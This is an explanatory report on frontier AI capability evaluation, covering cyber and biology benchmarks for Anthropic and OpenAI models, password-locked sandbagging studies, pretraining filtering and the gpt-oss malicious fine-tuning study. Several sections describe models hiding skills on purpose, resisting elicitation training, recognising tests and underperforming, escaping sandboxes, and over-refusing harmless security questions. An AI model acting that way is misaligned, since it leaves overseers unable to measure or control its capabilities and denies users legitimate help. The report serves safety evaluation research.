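
The best evidence for Anthropic's explanation is Opus 5's result on ExploitBench, where it achieved 99 full exploits, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8. If Anthropic did avoid cyber training, other improvements caused this increase, and Mythos Preview could have acquired much of its skill in the same way. This makes Anthropic's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

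Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as cyber training, since ordinary coding practice also builds cyber skills. Millidge and Anthropic could agree about most of what went into Mythos and still disagree about whether the company trained it for cybersecurity. The training data for Opus 5 included text generated by other, unnamed models. If a Mythos model generated some of that text, Opus 5 could have picked up cyber skills through distillation.

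Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the share of training tasks that involved security, or by training two versions of the same model, one with those tasks and one without. The second would be better because it would also measure how much the tasks contributed to the model's cybersecurity skills.

### What changed in later models

Mythos 5.1 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but exploited them more successfully. On ExploitBench, it produced full exploits in 54% of runs, compared with 32% for Mythos 5. Anthropic still places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers but says it is getting closer to the higher one, which is for models that can run whole operations by themselves and develop new offensive methods.

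The difference in measured cyber skills between the Opus and Mythos lines soon disappeared. In September 2026, two months after the release of Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. The summary of the Opus 5 card had described that model as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", but the Opus 5.5 summary contains no such statement.

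Anthropic may have begun to train the Opus line on cyber tasks, or it may only have dropped the sentence from the summary. General progress could also explain the change, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as a major step up from Opus 5 that performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. If Anthropic was still avoiding cyber training, that kept the Opus line behind at exploitation only briefly.

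Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is better than earlier Mythos models at finding vulnerabilities. It also says that in controlled tests the model was less likely to break out of the isolated environment it was supposed to work in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### Why a training statement cannot replace a test

Anthropic said of both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 that it had intentionally avoided training them on cyber tasks. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 produced 22 full exploits and Opus 5 produced 131. Nobody could have predicted either result from that statement alone, and anyone who assumed that Opus 5 would perform about as well as Opus 4.8 would have greatly underestimated it.

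Anthropic didn't rely on the statement either. It tested Opus 5, found that the model sometimes came close to Mythos 5, and gave it safeguards similar to those of Fable 5. Outsiders have even less reason to rely on a developer's account of its own training, because they can't check it.

A test can also mislead if the evaluator uses the wrong version of a model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on ten CyScenarioBench challenges, with five attempts at each, under the safeguards for different kinds of user.

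| Access | Successful attempts out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 0 (all blocked at the first prompt) |
| Approved for defensive work | 4 (the other 46 blocked at some point) |
| Approved for authorised attacks | 34 (none blocked) |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a success rate of 67.6% with no safeguards, almost the same as the 68% for users approved to carry out authorised attacks. The score of zero for ordinary users therefore measures how well the safeguards worked, not what the model could do.

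The 67.6% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 33.7%, which came from nine challenges instead of ten. Mythos 5's score on CyScenarioBench was 36.7% in Anthropic's launch post, according to Epoch AI, and 47.0% in the later card for Opus 5. Apparently, the choice of challenges or another detail of the test can change the score by ten points for the same model.

Anthropic's statement about Opus 5, if accurate, helps in judging how capable the model could become. Opus 5 often got most of the way to a full exploit without deliberate training, so a modest amount of training on the last steps might help it considerably.

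## Whether safety tuning removes a capability

Safety tuning rarely seems to delete a skill, though it changes the model's weights and so could in principle. Ordinary skills such as coding mostly survive it, and dangerous ones usually remain in the model even when it refuses requests to use them. Software that blocks requests, like the safeguards Anthropic tested on Opus 5.5, can keep users from a skill without changing the model. Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining comes closer than safety tuning to removing a skill, but it suits only some kinds of capabilities.

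### Ordinary skills

During safety tuning, developers reward a model for refusing to write malware, and in the same round of training they usually reward it for writing ordinary programs well. They do not intend to make it worse at programming or maths. If its coding ability falls, that is a side effect, which the developer has good reason to fix.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compares the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of the answers provide the reward. On multiple-choice questions from a range of exams, the model averaged 73.7% before this training and 74.0% after it. The training covered much more than safety, so a gain from something else could have offset a small loss from safety tuning. Exam questions also rarely give a model a reason to refuse.

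Newer models reason at length before answering, and safety measures can interfere with this reasoning. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) tested two small reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 series. They tried three ways of adding safety instructions or examples to the prompt, then measured how often the models gave harmful answers and how well they did on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

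| Model | Harmful answers on JailbreakBench | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| R1-8B, ordinary prompt | 33% | 88% |
| R1-8B, safety prompts | 17 to 27% | 75 to 81% |
| R1-7B, ordinary prompt | 45% | 92% |
| R1-7B, safety prompts | 23 to 34% | 81 to 87% |

Adding safety text to the prompt lowered the models' maths scores by 5 to 13 points. The models cannot have lost any ability, because a prompt does not change the weights, and the scores would go back up without the safety text. An evaluator who saw only the lower scores could easily mistake the drop for damage from safety training.

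Safety tuning itself can also weaken a model's other abilities. Li and colleagues report that reasoning models usually become clearly less capable after retraining on SafeChain, a collection of more than 50,000 harmful requests with safe, reasoned answers. Their own method adjusts only a few layers of the network and includes about 1,000 reasoning problems to preserve reasoning ability. They say it made four reasoning models safer without harming their reasoning. They have an interest in showing that their method beats an older one, but the Olmo results also suggest that the loss is avoidable, since Olmo's safety and contest maths scores both rose during its longer run of reinforcement learning.

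Safety tuning can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call *over-refusal*. A model might refuse to explain a security flaw to the programmer who is trying to fix it. Suppose a model would answer 80% of the questions on a security test correctly if it refused none, but it refuses 15% of them at random. It will score 68%, although its capability is unchanged. An evaluator can correct for this by counting refusals separately from wrong answers. That is harder when the model evades a question with a vague answer instead of openly refusing.

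Over-refusal should distort scores most in subjects like security and biology, where harmless and harmful questions look alike. Ordinary programming tests contain little that would trigger a refusal, so safety tuning probably explains little of the difference between two models' coding scores.

### Dangerous skills before and after safeguards

Evaluators may learn almost nothing about a model's dangerous skills from the released version's score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a test of influence operations, which are covert campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The released model refused to take part, so its result showed only that the refusals worked. The helpful-only version, which has no refusal training, did the work, and Anthropic could see how skilled the model was.

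Comparing versions of a model with and without safety tuning is the most direct way to find out whether the tuning removed a skill, but the comparison is imperfect. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that developers often train for safety and other goals together. There may therefore be no earlier version without refusals. The developer then has to make one, and it may differ from the released model in other ways too. Some supposedly unrestricted models also still refuse requests, as they did in a set of cybersecurity tests that Meta described as "without guardrails".

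Bowen and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, argue that developers should report both results because they answer different questions. A test before safeguards estimates the harm that someone could do by getting past the refusals or stealing the weights. A test after safeguards estimates how well the refusals work. The right decision about release depends on the combination:

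| Before safeguards | After safeguards | Bowen and colleagues' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Model reliably refuses | Probably safe to release, even with public weights |
| No dangerous capability found | Model often complies | May be safe now, but the next model will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous capability found | Model reliably refuses | May be safe as a controlled online service, but not with public weights |
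| Dangerous capability found | Model often complies | Not safe to deploy without stronger safeguards |

Testing refusals is worthwhile even if the model has no dangerous capabilities, because the developer will probably use similar safeguards on a more capable successor.

A test run before safeguards are added measures what a model can do at that point, but it may understate the risk of making the weights public, because anyone who has them can train the model further. This is why OpenAI deliberately trained one of its open-weight gpt-oss models to be more dangerous and tested the result before releasing the models.

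A stronger objection is that publishing both results might help attackers choose a model. Bowen and colleagues accept that some details should stay private. They suggest that developers give the full results to an approved government body and tell the public at least whether the model crossed a given threshold.

A survey of the industry in early 2025 found that few companies reported evaluation results both before and after safeguards were added. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Anthropic reported results for a "low-refusal" version of its models, without defining the term, and gave no results after safeguards. Google reported only results after safeguards for Gemini 1.5, even though customers could remove that model's refusals by fine-tuning it. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation with its V3 model. Outside evaluators mostly tested released models, perhaps because companies gave them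 nothing else.

Anthropic later reported cyber results for Opus 5.5 that cover three kinds of user and the model without safeguards, which is close to what Bowen and colleagues wanted.

### Hiding a skill on purpose

If a helpful-only model does badly on a dangerous task, an evaluator still has to find out whether the model lacks the skill or the test failed to bring it out. This is hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows whether the skill is there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding known skills in models.

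Researchers trained a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to copy a much weaker model's answers when it did not. For programming, for example, they made a model with 7 billion parameters imitate one with 1 billion. This *password-locked model* looks like a poor programmer without the password, but the researchers can use the password to measure how good it really is, which gives them a known target for any attempt to recover the skill.

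The researchers then tried to recover the skill by fine-tuning the model without using the password. On tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing a program, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A model can't learn to program from one example, so it must already have had the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a program.

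When the researchers fine-tuned a locked model on one area of maths, its performance also recovered in other areas. This usually happened even when they had locked each area with a different password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. An evaluator may therefore be able to uncover a dangerous skill by training a model on safer questions from a related field.

Fine-tuning worked less well with poor examples. When the researchers fine-tuned the locked model on answers from Llama 7B, an older model, it did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below its real ability. This is a problem for testing very capable models, because evaluators may not be able to produce examples as good as the model's best work.

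An evaluator without good examples can still use reinforcement learning if they can check answers. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in finding mistakes in code. It did much worse in maths, where the locked model was imitating a weak model that almost never got an answer right, so there were too few successes to reinforce.

Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their locks follow a simple rule, while a real model might hide a skill in a more complicated way. They also note that they trained the capable model on each task shortly before locking it, which may have left the skill unusually easy to find. To check whether locks added by fine-tuning are especially weak, they trained tiny models that were locked from the start. Unlocking those took two to four times as many examples, which was still a small number.

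The experiment is relevant to safety tuning. Training a model to give bad answers on thousands of problems left the skill almost intact, and training a model to refuse is a milder intervention because the model never has to practise doing the task badly. In 2023, Jain and colleagues had already described the usual effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain.

### Where newer experiments disagree

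Two follow-ups repeated the comparison with new methods of recovering the skill. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) changed a few of the model's internal signals to match those it shows when answering honestly. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) adjusted a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

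Both teams also tested models with a tougher lock that adds *circuit breaking*, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen material. They reported their results differently. Le and colleagues give the share of the gap that a method recovered:

recovery = (score after the attempt − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a locked model scores 20% without the password and 80% with it, a method that raises the score to 65% has recovered 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75%. A negative percentage means the method lowered the model's score. Niyigaba and colleagues report plain accuracy instead of this percentage.

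| Lock and method | Le and colleagues (share of gap) | Niyigaba and colleagues (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Password lock, fine-tuning | 90 to 103% | 18 to 39% |
| Password lock, team's own method | 94 to 101% | about 52% |
| Circuit-broken lock, fine-tuning | 19% or less | 29 to 58% |
| Circuit-broken lock, team's own method | −11% | 39 to 57% |

Le and colleagues based their password-lock results on 11 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They also tried adding random noise to the weights, which earlier researchers had proposed as a way to reveal hidden skills, but this recovered at most 3% of the gap.

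The teams disagree about fine-tuning on both kinds of lock, and in opposite directions. The number of examples may explain part of the disagreement about password locks. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main comparison of methods. If they used four here too, low scores would be expected, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. The scores also varied a lot between runs. For one model, full fine-tuning averaged 28% with a standard deviation of 17 points.

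Niyigaba and colleagues' own data show that the skill was still present. When they put five solved examples in the prompt, the two password-locked models scored 58% and 51%, well above their fine-tuned scores. An evaluator who relied on fine-tuning as the stronger method would have underestimated both models. Trying several methods and reporting the best result would have avoided this.

The disagreement about circuit breaking is harder to explain. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken model for their main test, while Niyigaba and colleagues used two from an earlier study. How answers are scored probably matters too. When Le and colleagues applied their method to a circuit-broken model from that earlier study, it seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they scored only the model's top-ranked answer letter. When they had the model generate free text instead, much of it was incoherent,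 and the recovery fell to 35%. A multiple-choice score can therefore make a skill look usable when it isn't.

A third paper, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), reports complete recovery of locked skills for two kinds of lock in three models. One lock is labelled "cb", probably for "circuit-broken". If so, the result contradicts Le and colleagues' finding that every method they tried failed on such a lock. The paper also reports that a wrong password in the right format worked as well as the correct one. The models had apparently learned to react to something that looks like a password, so skills locked this way may be easier to recover than skills a model hides for its own reasons.

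Circuit breaking had not removed the skill from Le and colleagues' model, even where every other attempt to elicit it failed. When they supplied the password, the circuit-broken model still performed almost as well as the original. An evaluator without the password could have fine-tuned the model, recovered almost none of the skill and wrongly concluded that the model was harmless.

Le and colleagues also found that the internal signal they adjust depends on how the model learned to hide its skill, which makes their method harder to use on real models. A signal from a model instructed to do badly recovered none of the hidden performance in a model trained with a password lock. The subject of the questions matters much less. A signal found with school science questions recovered about 90% of the performance gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. But an evaluator who suspects a model of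 underperforming usually won't know how it came to do so, and will need at least a few examples of it answering honestly.

### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by never teaching it to the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They left the text unfiltered for one model and, for the others, removed documents about subjects related to biological weapons.

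Their filter first checked every document against a list of technical terms. Over 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The researchers removed the rest, about 8.4%, from the main pretraining text. For a shorter final stage of training, one version of the filter sent the flagged documents to a small language model and restored those the model classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

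The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. To fix this, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

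The knowledge was also hard to put back into the filtered models. After the researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, the models still did poorly on the questions. Defences added after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much training. One of them, circuit breaking, wore off even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a customer could undo it by accident.

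In the password-lock experiments, a few examples were often enough to recover a hidden skill, but training the filtered models on hundreds of millions of tokens did not restore the missing knowledge. This is good evidence that they never had it. However, the extra text was only about 0.06% of the size of the pretraining data, and a well-funded group could use far more. The models were also small by current standards, and the questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack.

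Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. They note that a model adds little in this case, because a person who can find the paper can also read it. This point is less reassuring when the model is an agent that can search for, compare and combine hundreds of papers.

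Circuit breaking made models fail these questions even when they were given the answer, so it works in a case where filtering does not. It also has a drawback similar to over-refusal, since the questions came from published research and a biologist might have good reasons to ask them. No defence or combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the text.

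A developer that keeps its weights private could filter dangerous material out of pretraining, then give trusted scientists a version of the model with access to a database of the missing material. Other users would get a model that lacks this knowledge, rather than one that contains it but is trained to refuse requests for it.

Filtering suits this kind of knowledge because the facts are specialised and appear in a small, recognisable part of the training text. A model that has never read about a particular laboratory technique cannot easily work out the details by practising something else. Filtering is less suited to coding, because programs and discussions of programs appear throughout the training text and developers want their models to learn from them.

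Offensive cyber skills are closer to coding than to specialised biology. Explanations of how to fix a security flaw usually reveal how the flaw works, so removing everything useful to an attacker from the training data would also make the model worse at writing secure software. Even a perfect filter might not keep the model from learning offensive skills, because they can develop from general programming practice, as they may have done in Opus 5. The overlap with coding probably also makes it hard to reduce cyber skills after pretraining, as Anthropic tried to do with Opus 4.7.

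Outsiders can't easily tell how heavily a commercial model's training data was filtered. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. Without those details, an evaluator who sees a model score low in a filtered subject still has to test whether a little further training would raise the score.

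### When training for reasoning weakens refusals

Training for a capability can also affect safety. The two reasoning models in Li and colleagues' maths comparison had both learned to reason by training on long worked solutions. They gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of JailbreakBench requests, notably more than ordinary safety-tuned models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Li and colleagues think that this training masked the models' safe behaviour without removing it. The safety prompts support this view, since they reduced harmful answers without retraining. In another experiment, the researchers disabled the parts of each network that were most active in reasoning. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, while disabling randomly chosen parts of the same kind made no difference.

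Another possible reading of that experiment is that a model that can no longer reason well gives fewer harmful answers partly because it is worse at answering anything difficult. The comparison with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 is also not a true before-and-after test, because DeepSeek did not build these two models from safety-tuned ones. Some of the difference may come from safety training that DeepSeek's two models never had.

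Reasoning training does not always weaken a model's refusals. Olmo's safety score rose during its reinforcement learning. Olmo had already learned from safety examples during fine-tuning, which may be why its refusals did not weaken.

Training that improves a model's reasoning may also make it more capable of harm and more likely to comply with harmful requests. A refusal rate measured before that training is no longer reliable, even if the developer hasn't changed the safety data.

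## OpenAI's gpt-oss: training a dangerous skill to measure it

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models whose weights anyone can download. Refusals give little protection in such a model, because users can train them away and then train the model further in a dangerous skill. OpenAI also can't withdraw the weights or add safeguards later. So before the release, it did some of this training itself and measured how capable the model became.

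*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method *malicious fine-tuning*. Developers of earlier open models, such as Gemma and Llama 3, had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates are useful, but we can learn little from them about what the model could do if someone retrained it.

### The design

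The team imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, relevant data and a compute budget of $1 million to $10 million. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the team trained the larger of the two models, which has about 117 billion parameters, with the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

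OpenAI made three altered versions of gpt-oss. It trained a helpful-only version by rewarding compliance with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without lowering general science scores. It also trained the biology version on specialist questions and taught it to use a web browser better. It trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition problems in which the player breaks into a program to find hidden text, and kept the professional-level challenges for testing.

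OpenAI wanted to know whether any version reached "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards. In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its o3 model to be below High in both subjects, so it used o3 as a reference point. It also tested three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether gpt-oss would add much to what attackers could already download.

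### Results in biology

The team used four main biology tests and compared the models with experts who hold PhDs. The expert scores below come from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Biology version against experts | Biology version against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | Higher | Below o3, level with the open models |
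| Unwritten laboratory knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | Lower | One point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Lower | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Below o3, above the open models |

The released model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give them, while the biology version beat the experts. The biology version was weakest at finding errors in laboratory procedures, where it did worse than the experts even though the team had added training material for this skill.

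SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered models scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. After a broader assessment that included tasks for agents and manual probing, SecureBio judged the altered gpt-oss less reliable than o3 overall.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a browser, but it didn't fine-tune any of the rival open models, and most of them had no browser. Those models can therefore do better than their scores suggest, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it probably is.

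### Results in cybersecurity

Training on the 264 challenges raised the professional-level score only slightly, by an amount that could be chance. According to the model card, the cybersecurity version scored three points below o3 when both had 12 attempts at each challenge. None of the models completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without help. Wallace and colleagues report some successes when the models received hints, but OpenAI reports none in the model card. The paper's results come from a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's from the released one, which may explain the difference.

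The team tried several other ways to raise the score. It fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger OpenAI model, and it let gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four points.

More attempts would help, but slowly. The team estimated how slowly with this formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, *k* is the number of attempts, and α allows for a model that keeps making the same mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α were 0.5, 367 attempts would be equivalent to only about 19 independent ones. The team fitted the formula to its results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code in private, but each failure against a live system risks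 detection.

### Why the two subjects responded differently

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of the browser. Neither could help much with cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests. The cybersecurity version didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and it found useful information by browsing in only 4%.

The two subjects therefore differed more in what the starting scores measured than in how much new skill the model learned. Safety tuning had pushed one of the starting biology scores down to zero, while the starting cybersecurity scores were already close to what the model could do.

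gpt-oss usually failed at cybersecurity tasks for reasons that had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or gave up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that cybersecurity training did little to fix these habits, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for agentic work. They applied the same reasoning to AI research skills, which they did not fine-tune the model for. Its original training included many software engineering and research tasks, so they thought the elicitation gap there was probably small.

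That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it. Another possible explanation for the cybersecurity result is that 264 challenges were too few. Together AI's coding agent, which improved a great deal, practised on 4,500 tasks. With thousands of varied security tasks, gpt-oss might have improved more.

Broader agentic training might also have helped. If Anthropic did avoid cyber training for Claude Opus 5, general improvements alone made that model far better at writing exploits than its predecessor. The gpt-oss result is good evidence that a small amount of specialised training adds little to a model that has already had extensive agentic training. It is much weaker evidence about what another large round of general training would add, though few attackers could carry one out.

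The study also tested the effect of reducing biology text in pretraining. OpenAI had roughly halved several sources of it for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology text had not been reduced in this way. This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues' success with filtering, because they tried to remove a dangerous subject altogether, and a model may still learn most of a subject from half of a large body of text.

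Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little from quickly adding more biology text. But a separate filter had removed the most hazardous documents from gpt-oss's pretraining data, and they acknowledge that restoring those documents might raise the model's capabilities further.

### The decision to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risk assessments, concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either subject, even after fine-tuning. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

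The second conclusion depended partly on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally stronger. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the testing and were close enough to gpt-oss that releasing it looked like a small step. Wallace and colleagues recognise that a series of releases could each add little and together reach a dangerous level, so they recommend judging a model's absolute capability as well as comparing it with existing models.

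Outside reviewers examined the method before the release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI carried out five of the urgent ones and part of the sixth. The review was narrow because OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

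OpenAI only partly met one recommendation, to state clearly what would count as High. It told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not reveal them. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether gpt-oss was far below High or just below it. This matters because o3, the study's reference point, was itself close to High, according to METR. Before OpenAI introduced the test with unpublished procedures, o3 had scored above an expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but the one on errors in published procedures. Whether a model beats experts also depends on the baseline. On unwritten laboratory knowledge, OpenAI reports that every model beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers.

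### When a failed attempt limits the risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out two conditions under which a result like this can put an upper limit on how dangerous a model might be. It describes elicitation as a substitution. Developers can't test the real attackers, so they use evaluators who are at least as capable, and they test a version of the model trained to do its best because they can't be sure how the model will behave after release.

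The first condition is that the evaluators must match any realistic attacker. In Redwood's example, a developer hires 100 full-time contractors to try to misuse a model. They outnumber the lone terrorists who might plausibly try, and each contractor is probably more skilled, so if the contractors fail, the terrorists would probably fail too.

The second condition is that the model must not be holding back. Fine-tuning can remove deliberate underperformance, but only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and loses reward for it. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, train on five and test on the others. A model that holds back only on one of the test tasks would never lose reward for it. Reinforcement learning also can't reinforce a good approach that the model never tries. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) showed that research models built to hold back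 can resist this kind of training.

OpenAI probably met the first condition for biology, where High capability is about helping novices. Its researchers had far better training methods than a novice would, and assembling some of their data took expertise a novice would lack. The main gap is that a more capable group might do the work for novices. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI had excluded that case from the review.

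The condition is harder to meet in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from cyberattacks to come from advanced attackers, who may have better data than OpenAI used. For example, the training challenges included no previously unknown flaws in real software, but an intelligence agency may have a private collection of them. OpenAI's test is therefore probably a better measure of what ordinary criminals could do with the model than of what states could do.

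As for the second condition, the study did not directly test whether gpt-oss was performing below its ability, but some indirect evidence suggests it wasn't. Redwood regards an unsurprising pattern of strengths and weaknesses as reassuring, and gpt-oss scored close to o4-mini in both general subjects and biology. However, OpenAI trained the two models by similar methods, so they could share a tendency to underperform.

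The attempt to teach gpt-oss from a stronger model's successes is better evidence. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few good examples were often enough to recover a skill hidden behind a password. OpenAI gave gpt-oss many good examples of cybersecurity work, and it did not improve. One of Redwood's concerns is that a model might recognise that another model wrote the examples and copy them only during training. OpenAI also tried having gpt-oss reword the examples first, which makes this less likely.

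The Redwood post expressed doubt that models at the time could hold back in such a targeted way. Evaluators can't assume the same of newer models. A Redwood Research post about tests of whether models can act covertly argues that models probably recognise such tests and could plausibly underperform on purpose.

### Costs, dangers and better methods

Fine-tuning a model for each dangerous skill takes experts, data and compute. OpenAI has not published what its experiments cost, but it imagined an attacker who could easily afford to pretrain the larger gpt-oss model. That took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed $2 per hour. A leading developer can easily afford a test on this scale, but a university that wants to release a small model may not be able to. The university could start by removing refusals and adding a browser, two steps that together accounted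 for most of the biology gains, but it would not know how much a full attempt might add.

The test also creates the more dangerous model whose risks it is meant to measure. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that developing a powerful model and using it internally can put the public at risk. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe determined states could already steal the weights of leading models.

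For gpt-oss, this danger was small. OpenAI kept the altered weights private and described the training only in general terms. The altered models were also mostly weaker than the helpful-only o3, which OpenAI already had, so a thief would have had little reason to prefer them. Fine-tuning a frontier model, however, might produce the most dangerous system in existence. The developer would have to secure the altered model at least as well as its best product, and might reasonably assume that the dangerous capability exists instead of creating it.

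Better methods are a more serious problem for open models. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software around the model, and they note that dividing work among several agents has improved results elsewhere. Someone may invent a much better training method next year and apply it to gpt-oss. Redwood doubts that any team of evaluators can stand in for the entire machine learning research community.

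Redwood proposes repeating the test as methods improve, but this works only if the developer can respond to a worrying result. A developer that has kept its weights private can restrict access or add safeguards, whereas OpenAI can't recall the copies of gpt-oss if a repeated test shows that the model has become dangerous. A developer therefore needs to leave a margin for improvements in these methods before it releases weights. OpenAI seems to accept the general point, since under its policy any single attempt at elicitation counts as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. But outsiders can't judge the margin it left for gpt-oss without knowing the thresholds.

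### How common such testing is

Evaluators have wanted to use fine-tuning for years. In Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, one of the model's outside testers said they could not fine-tune it at the time, so they corrected some of its mistakes by hand to estimate what it could do if fine-tuning removed them. They hoped to use fine-tuning in future.

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a LessWrong post by a former OpenAI employee, later reviewed what developers had published about their tests. It reports that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for particular dangerous tasks, and that it was unclear whether the company was doing so. A commenter recalled warning colleagues in 2022 that dangerous-capability tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. The colleagues agreed that it eventually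 would, but almost three years later the commenter was sad to learn that it was still not the norm.

With gpt-oss, OpenAI did what it had promised for at least one open model and two kinds of risk, but that doesn't establish a general practice. In June 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticised OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for eliciting too little of their models' capabilities and for publishing too little for outsiders to tell how much they had missed. In 2026, Jang and colleagues wrote that frontier developers already use reinforcement learning to bring out dangerous capabilities before a release, but they cited only the gpt-oss study as an example.

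Testing a helpful-only model is a weaker check, because the model no longer refuses but has had no extra training in the dangerous skill. This check may be enough if the original training already covered the skill well, as it perhaps did for gpt-oss in cybersecurity. If the developer didn't train for the skill or deliberately avoided it, the developer can't know in advance whether the check is enough, and a low score may be far below what the model would reach after a few weeks of training.

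Some developers have less need for the stronger test. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, so its case for releasing it depended on safeguards rather than on the model lacking the skill. Fine-tuning is most valuable when a developer wants to argue that a model is too weak to need those safeguards, or when it plans to publish the weights and will then lose control of them.

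## METR's time horizons for heavily trained software tasks

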